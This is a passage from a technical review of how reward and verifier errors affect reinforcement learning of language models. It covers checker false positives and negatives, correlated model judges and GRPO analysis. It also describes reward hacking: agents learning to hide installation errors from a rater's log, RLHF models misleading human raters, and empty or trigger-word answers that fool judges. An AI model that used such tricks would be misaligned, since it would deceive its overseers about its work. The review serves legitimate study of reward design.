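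The formula has two parts because the designer has two problems. Safe outcomes are rare, so specifying one takes information. The designer also doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so must in effect list enough safe outcomes to include one it can reach. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the list needs about a million entries.

When V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If q is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a proxy learned only from comparisons would need at least 4 billion of them. A reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with much more information than one trained only on comparisons, because human writing contains a lot of information about what people want.

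Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement is far larger. They estimate that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the first part of their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, singling out the safe ones takes about 10 bits, however detailed each outcome is.

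They also prove that some proxy does better than V₀ if the optimisation is weak enough, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain. The proof assumes that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The result agrees with the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where a little optimisation helped.

### How well the assumptions fit real training

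The main theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome carries no information about the reward of any other. Reward models can work only if this is false, because they judge new answers by their similarity to old ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where q is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that the extension barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments.

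That argument is weaker for broad groups. An electricity grid can run normally tomorrow in countless slightly different ways, and an operator can nearly always bring about one of them. If a group like that is always within reach, q is 1 and the requirement in the example drops from 4 billion bits to 4 bits. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can achieve. But much of what people want is to keep things that already exist, which may be easier than reaching an arbitrary outcome.

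In the theorem, the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Cursor, by contrast, can revise its coding model's reward and release a new version within hours. Marklund and colleagues suggest that this kind of continual updating might avoid the result. Developers also stop training early and usually deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

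A test suite meets the requirement that the reward depend only on outcomes better than a rater who reads an answer and judges it directly. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards meet it best, but Silver and Sutton also want people to keep adjusting the reward. So whether the theorem applies to an agent with such a reward depends largely on whether those adjustments keep working.

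## How sensors, checkers, model judges and people err

Correctness is a sound basis for rewarding arithmetic, but some instrument has to check the answers, and every available instrument makes mistakes. This error, m − p in the notation used for the cleaning robot, remains even when the designer has chosen the right basis. A sensor such as a step counter can be wrong by a little or a lot. A reward of 0 or 1 can be wrong only as a false positive, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false negative, which withholds the reward from a right one.

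The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that receive a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that do not. Many papers instead report *recall*, which is one minus the false-negative rate, and *precision*, the share of rewarded answers that are right. Precision also depends on how many of the answers are right to begin with. If 500 of 1,000 answers are right, a checker with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and a false-negative rate of 14 per cent rewards 430 right answers and 25 wrong ones, a precision of about 95 per cent. If only 50 are right, the same checker rewards 43 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so more than half of its rewards go to wrong answers.

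Gupta and Joshi list four sources of error in checking a response against a stored reference. The reference may be wrong, as are 11 per cent of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. The checker may extract the wrong part of the response, and extraction alone can move scores on the MATH test by up to ten points. The checker may also compare the response with the reference incorrectly. Finally, a model with access to the checker may be able to alter it.

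### Answer checkers

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong model's answers to problems from four training sets. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, and these agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision was above 99 per cent, but recall, the share of right answers accepted, averaged 86 per cent and fell to 78 per cent on the hardest set. It was below 60 per cent on general science questions. Such a checker may fail to match "180 minutes" to a stored answer of "3 hours". Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can be written in more ways.

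*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures false negatives without labels. It rewrites a stored answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects the rewrite has made an error. Across 4,990 stored answers, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of such rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. Difficult notation caused few of the failures. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of them. Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the percentages show where checkers fail but not how often they fail in training.

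The same audit found that one checker accepts some wrong answers because it compares numbers with a tolerance of 0.01 per cent, which is wide enough to accept 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the true answer was below 10,000, and accepted all 206 when the true answer was 10,000 or more. The average false-positive rate of 16 per cent would not reveal this pattern to a developer.

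Another audit, which Gupta and Joshi cite, examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 per cent were right. This is a share of rejections, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of right answers. The share of rejections that are mistaken grows as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker accepts 86 per cent of right answers and rejects all wrong ones. Then 12 per cent of its rejections are mistakes when the model is right half the time, rising to 56 per cent when the model is right 90 per cent of the time.

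### Test suites and proof checkers

A test suite accepts any program whose faults lie outside the cases it covers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29 per cent, depending on the number of attempts allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5 per cent when it could keep trying. The attacker's rates are higher than ordinary programming mistakes would produce, because it was searching for such patches.

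Adding tests does not always help, because new tests can reject correct programs, replacing false positives with false negatives. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a longer suite rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. When language models wrote new tests to close the gaps in existing suites, 61.9 per cent of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

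A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but the formal statement being proved may not express the problem that somebody meant to pose. Suppose a translator writes a theorem about all even primes greater than 2. There are none, so any conclusion about them is provable, and a learner could collect the reward without doing the intended mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and raised 4,833 findings. The 398 that they could prove mechanically included false statements with counterexamples, theorems whose hypotheses nothing satisfies, and unsound axioms. Missing hypotheses and simplified problems were also common. Such faults can inflate a system's score by making problems trivial or lower it by making them impossible.

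The risk is greater when a model does the translation during training. Gupta and Joshi report that one system, which translated answers into Lean statements before proving them, had a precision of 84.5 per cent, far below the near-certainty people associate with a formal proof.

### Model judges

A language model used as a judge can recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, showed the opposite tendency in another test, where it accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

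Some model judges approve responses that contain no answer, sometimes just a lone colon or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Across a set of such responses, false-positive rates averaged 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of empty or manipulative response on a range of judges. One judge built on a small mathematics model accepted 77.9 per cent of responses that offered an explanation in place of the answer. xVerify-3B accepted at most about 1 per cent in each of the six categories they highlight. According to them, xVerify is harder to fool because it only classifies a response as right or wrong, while most judges first write out their reasoning, which the response can steer. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but the 72-billion-parameter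 Qwen model specialised in mathematics accepted 12 per cent of the attacks on average, ten times as many as the general model of the same size.

Judges are also sensitive to details that should not matter. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reordering the options or moving the instructions can change scores by as much as the improvements that papers report.

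### Nine judges, about two votes

An obvious remedy is to let several judges vote. If nine judges were each right 70 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine leading models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as the right answer.

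The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At φ = 0 every judge counts in full, and at φ = 1 the whole panel is worth one judge. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only about 2.6.

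The panel of nine judges was right on 72 per cent of items, barely better than the best single judge, who scored 71.8 per cent. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes predicted about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy or modelling their errors closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the simulation's.

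Judges could fail together because some items are hard for all of them, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall on these items. The panel also gave two effective votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Kohli did not train a model against the panel, but the result suggests that an answer that fools one judge will often fool most of them.

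### Raters who see only part of what happened

People whose judgements set the reward can judge only what they see. The shoppers whom Liang and colleagues simulated could not see the products' features. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general case in which the agent sees the whole situation and the rater sees only part of it. Their rater is otherwise ideal. It forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the episode with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training then produces the policy whose episodes look best to the rater.

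In one example, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer, and the rater reads only the log. After installing a driver, the agent can skip a second package called CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it while keeping error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failed installation.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4 points, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −3 and skipping the installation 0. A trusting rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that silence means a hidden failure, and so values silence at −0.3. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 90 per cent and values silence at −2.7.

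| What the agent does | True average value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| Tries, with errors shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.65 |

An agent trained on a trusting rater's ratings learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and the rater overestimates it by more on average. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

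A suspicious rater can cause the opposite fault. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, and the rater takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent learns to print a long log that proves it did the work, although the user would rather not have the log. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces the rater's underestimate of its work but makes the result worse for the user. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a supervision meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

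They prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever the rater's view leads training to the wrong policy, provided that the same situation always looks the same to the rater. The reason is short. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value. Its overestimate minus its underestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, so it has a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

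If the designer knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log, training could account for those beliefs. In four tiny simulations, doing so led to the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. It can't always work, because the ratings may lack the necessary information. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no set of ratings can reveal how much the user minds the suppression. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), includes a simpler precaution for some cases, showing the reward model only what the rater saw. Otherwise the reward model may learn to base its scores on facts that played no part in the rater's judgement.

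### Training on approval

Raters can also err when they have all the information they need but too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it against two different reward models learned from human judgements. They trained another model to write programs that had to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

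They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The table gives the results for 250 questions of each type.

| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, task-specific reward model | Programs |
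|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' errors, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more often correct than before. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The raters were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained story model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but often passed every test a rater wrote. When the team trained the models on true correctness instead, they improved and their mistakes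 misled raters far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, questions how typical this training was. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The model being trained was given only the opening, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain enough to answer the question. It could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so the model being trained could learn little except how to sound convincing.

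The critics reran one of the three settings with the full story, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the hacking did not return. They say Wen's team defended the missing story by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't read it either. The critics reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

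Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people approved many more of the trained models' wrong answers still holds. The critique weakens the claim that normal training would produce such answers, especially for the stories. The programming result is better supported, although the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

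Later work also finds higher ratings alongside less reliable content. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80 per cent. In a simulated marketplace, it also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading selections of true facts more common. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains why such training is likely to produce invented references. Raters can distinguish a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced by looking up the sources, but rating schemes leave out this laborious step.

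### Accuracy that changes during training

Wen's raters had the same skills and time limit for both sets of outputs, but they made more mistakes on the second set. Training had changed the outputs they were judging, as it had for the reward model that overrated one rare trick.

A grader's error rate can rise during training even if the model never learns to exploit the grader. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of careless errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones. When nine-tenths of the errors are careless, the judge catches 83 per cent of all errors. If training removes most of the careless errors, so that nine-tenths of the remaining ones are subtle, the judge catches 27 per cent. The model makes fewer errors than before, but the judge now rewards most of them.

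Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers without a reference solution and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the answering model became stronger. How often judges rejected right answers depended instead on the difficulty of the problem, from 49 per cent on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.6 per cent on the easiest. Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not follow one through training, so their results only suggest what to expect as a model improves.

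Huang and colleagues followed a grader through training. They fine-tuned a small judge on labelled verdicts, which raised its precision on a fixed sample from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. For about 450 training steps, its rewards matched those based on GPT-4o's verdicts. Then its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell, because the model being trained had learned to output a single bracket or a page of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The judge was not exploited this way in training when used without fine-tuning, although it accepted 23.6 per cent of such empty symbols in a direct test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the flaw. With xVerify as the judge, rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

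The reward record usually can't reveal this drift. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available in ordinary training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, because a right answer and an accepted wrong one both get a reward of 1. Somebody has to keep checking samples of the rewarded answers by other means as the model changes.

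### What the instrument measures

Each of these error rates comes from comparing an instrument with a standard its testers trusted more, such as a stored answer, a longer test suite or GPT-4o. The comparison can't show whether that standard is right. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether an instrument measures what it claims to measure, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out the kinds of evidence needed to judge it. For example, the test questions for a reward model labelled "helpfulness" should cover every sort of help, including justified refusals, and not only the sorts that are easy to score. A high score should predict something outside the test, such as whether users finish their tasks. The score should also rise with other measures of help, but not merely because an answer is long.

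Agreement between raters does not guarantee that their ratings are correct. Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted record can agree perfectly, and their agreement is then no evidence of what really happened. An exact scoring rule does not guarantee validity either. In one benchmark that Caban cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares the errors from measuring the right quantity noisily with those from measuring the wrong quantity exactly. Its experiment starts with an exact verifier that scores both a decision and the reasons cited for it, then degrades one part of the scoring at a time. With 15 per cent noise added to the step that extracts the reasons, the verifier ranked the worse of two texts higher 14 per cent of the time. When it scored the decision perfectly but ignored the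 reasons, it did so 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Most automatic checks for language models also ignore the reasoning.

Learned sensors raise the same difficulty. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) gives the example of two thermometers calibrated by machine learning. Both can have a low average error, which would satisfy most machine-learning tests, and still disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. A physicist would conclude that at least one of them is not measuring temperature properly. Žliobaitė proposes training several instruments in the same way and comparing their readings where the measured quantity has not changed. Systematic disagreement would reveal a fault, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the instruments are right, because instruments trained on similar data can share mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

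## What measuring errors do to training

Two checkers with the same error rates can affect training differently. One may only slow it down, while the other leaves the model unable to solve problems it could solve before. The effect depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the model can learn, and on how the training method turns rewards into updates.

### The group-relative update

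Most of the experiments use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes G answers, y₁ to y_G, to the same problem x, and the checker gives each answer a measured reward mᵢ. GRPO converts each reward into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (mᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

It then changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

Here ∇log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction of change that makes answer yᵢ more likely most quickly, and η sets the size of the step.

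When three of eight answers pass, dividing by the standard deviation changes the advantage of each pass from +0.625 to +1.29 and that of each failure from −0.375 to −0.77. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so the division gives a rare success extra weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

### How random errors shrink the signal

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as though the checker tossed a weighted coin before giving its verdict. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The gap between them is

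J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

If a share c of the answers is right, the group's average reward is ρ⁺ + Jc. Subtracting this average leaves J(1 − c) for a right answer and −Jc for a wrong one. With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J. The table shows the values for a group in which half the answers are right, with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 30 per cent, so J = 0.6.

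| Average over many groups | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Right answer minus group average | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Wrong answer minus group average | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The training signal falls to 60 per cent of its former strength but keeps its direction. In any single group, wrong answers may still score higher than right ones by chance.

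*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor, equal to the standard deviation of the true rewards divided by that of the measured ones. In the example, the signal keeps 61 per cent of its strength when half the answers are right, 49 per cent when a tenth are right and 38 per cent when nine-tenths are. The same checker therefore weakens the signal more on problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

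### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors change only how fast a model learns or also where it ends up. Let w be the probability that the model gets a particular problem wrong, and σ the standard deviation of the measured rewards. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, and in the simplest case w changes according to

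dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

One factor of w(1 − w) arises because GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group, which works only when the group contains both right and wrong answers. The other arises because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard for the model to shift.

If J is positive, w falls towards zero and the model learns. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move either way. If J is negative, w rises towards 1 and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition. If the model never solves a problem, w stays at 1 for that problem whatever the checker does, because the model gives no right answers to reinforce.

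By this account, when J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its final result. At J = 0.5, a model would need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They reversed unit test results at random, at rates they controlled, and did five training runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

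| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, which a difference in σ can explain. On a problem that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, a checker that makes only false negatives rewards few answers, so σ is about 0.19. A checker that makes only false positives rewards most answers, and σ is about 0.44. The equation therefore predicts that the model learns more than twice as fast with the first checker as with the second.

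Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, so these runs do not show that a model trained with a noisy checker eventually catches up.

### Why the gap may not close

Even if the equation is right, catching up can take much longer than J suggests. With the 10 and 30 per cent error rates, a model that gets half its answers wrong improves at 61 per cent of the speed it would with an error-free checker. Once only 1 per cent of its answers are wrong, that falls to 13 per cent. The checker still rejects 30 per cent of right answers, so the rewards keep varying, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. A developer with a fixed budget would see lower final accuracy as a result.

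A penalty for drifting from the original model can make the accuracy lost to checking errors permanent. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and random errors weaken only the reward. Suppose a model starts with 20 per cent accuracy and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.25. Without GRPO's division, the odds of a right answer at the balance point are e^(J/β) times the starting odds. Accuracy levels off at 93 per cent with a perfect checker (J = 1) and at 73 per cent with a checker whose J is 0.6, however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the division is used, though it stays above the starting level.

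Their experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed budget, and random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 35.0 per cent at J = 0.1, compared with 65.7 per cent with true rewards. Part of the loss may come from the set-up, since Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping, which these runs left out, raised one noisy result by about 6 points.

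*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests more directly whether extra computing can make up for a noisy checker. It varied the number of attempts per problem for two small Qwen models on GSM8K, and the gap in accuracy persisted even with substantially more computing. This counts against a simple tradeoff between computing and accuracy, but it is weaker evidence against the equation, in which time means training steps. More attempts per step average out the luck in each group but leave J unchanged.

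### Errors that follow a pattern

An error is *systematic* if it depends on a property of the answer other than its correctness, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the checker's error rates may change a lot during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write. They added one fault at a time to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of the sums right.

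| Fault added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10 per cent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
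| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends near it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well below the clean result, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The OLMo run with half its right answers rejected is labeled a delay, but it fits that description poorly because it finished 13.5 points below the clean run.

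Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost no right answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker rewarded near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50. The advantages within each group were then nearly all zero, so the models had little left to learn from. Rewarding near misses on only one side of the true answer did even more harm, especially to OLMo, although such a checker makes fewer errors at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

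### Which false positives spread

Rewarding "Certainly" had a different effect from rewarding "python" because the models learned more than the words. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before mostly sound working, while the model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program that it could not run, then made up the output.

The equation in *Rate or Fate?* does not allow for such a collapse. These checkers never rejected a right answer, so J was one minus the false-positive rate and could not be negative. But the equation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded. Suppose that ordinary answers are right 25 per cent of the time and Python-style answers 5 per cent, and that the faulty checker rewards every Python-style answer but only the right ordinary ones. The average reward is then 0.25 for ordinary answers and 1 for Python-style answers.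 If Python-style answers take over, the average reward rises to 1 while accuracy falls to 5 per cent.

Egashira and colleagues measure the connection between a trigger and correctness by its *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. For example, if one answer in a group of four is right, that answer has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58 in that group, while a phrase that appears in two wrong answers has −0.58.

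To see how this affected training, they ran OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Each phrase had appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers. The table shows four of them.

| Phrase that earned a reward | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
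| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread even if they were rare at first, and accuracy plateaued. Whether phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers spread depended on how common they were at first. "Let me verify" died out as the model learned to solve the sums, but "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, was common enough to take over. The model ended up repeating the instructions without giving an answer.

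A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the trigger "python" during training, and its results were close to those with a perfect checker.

Unreliable triggers are also less dangerous. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, possibly because ordinary answers could earn more. In the example above, Python-style answers would earn about 0.53 on average at that rate, and ordinary answers would earn more once the model got a little over half of its sums right.

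### False positives in a real test suite

The false positives in these experiments were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied those that the tests for the MBPP programming problems already produce. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the measures and thresholds before collecting the data. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems with rewards from either the original tests, about three per problem, or about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Training under each condition ran for 400 steps with five random seeds.

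The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, scored with the longer suites, they did only 0.20 points worse. The 90 per cent confidence interval for that gap was −0.42 to 0.74 points, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. A developer who trusted the training reward would have overestimated the model, but the false rewards had no measurable effect on its performance on new problems.

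On problems whose original tests were known to be weak, 45.9 per cent of rewards were false, meaning they went to programs that failed the longer suite, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other problems. Zhang could largely predict which problems would produce false rewards by checking 16 programs per problem from the untrained model. The share of false rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained model was already writing the same kinds of wrong program.

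One likely reason is that no single output produced the errors across problems. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem won't earn a reward on the next, whereas "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum.

The result applies to small models and short training. Both groups improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, so there was little progress for false rewards to prevent. A larger model trained longer might also find a trick that works across many test suites.

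Some real checkers have general triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model with a judge that accepted empty openings. 94 per cent of the model's answers came to contain only "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Harmless noise and destructive noise

*An imperfect verifier is good enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) seems from its title to contradict *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference mostly to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the rewards in up to 15 per cent of groups, chosen at random, and the best result stayed within two points of the clean run. Zhu and Kang replaced stored answers with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell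 by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

A random reversal spreads the reward over whatever wrong answers the model happens to give. When the stored answer is one of the model's own common mistakes, training rewards that same mistake every time the problem comes up. Unlike "python", though, it does not reward the same behaviour on other problems, which may be why accuracy fell gradually and did not collapse.

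The length of training and the KL penalty explain only some of the remaining disagreement, and J alone can't account for two further results. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, against 75.9 per cent without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, when J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing all the rewards in 15 per cent of groups did.

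Random reversals also poorly represent the errors a model judge makes. When Plesner and colleagues used a verifier with 4 billion parameters, training plateaued with a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a verifier with 30 billion. Developers can't tell from an imperfect checker's error rate alone whether it is good enough, so they need to test that checker.

### Correcting the rewards

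If a developer knows the rates of random error, the rewards can be adjusted so that they are right on average:

corrected reward = (m − ρ⁺) / J

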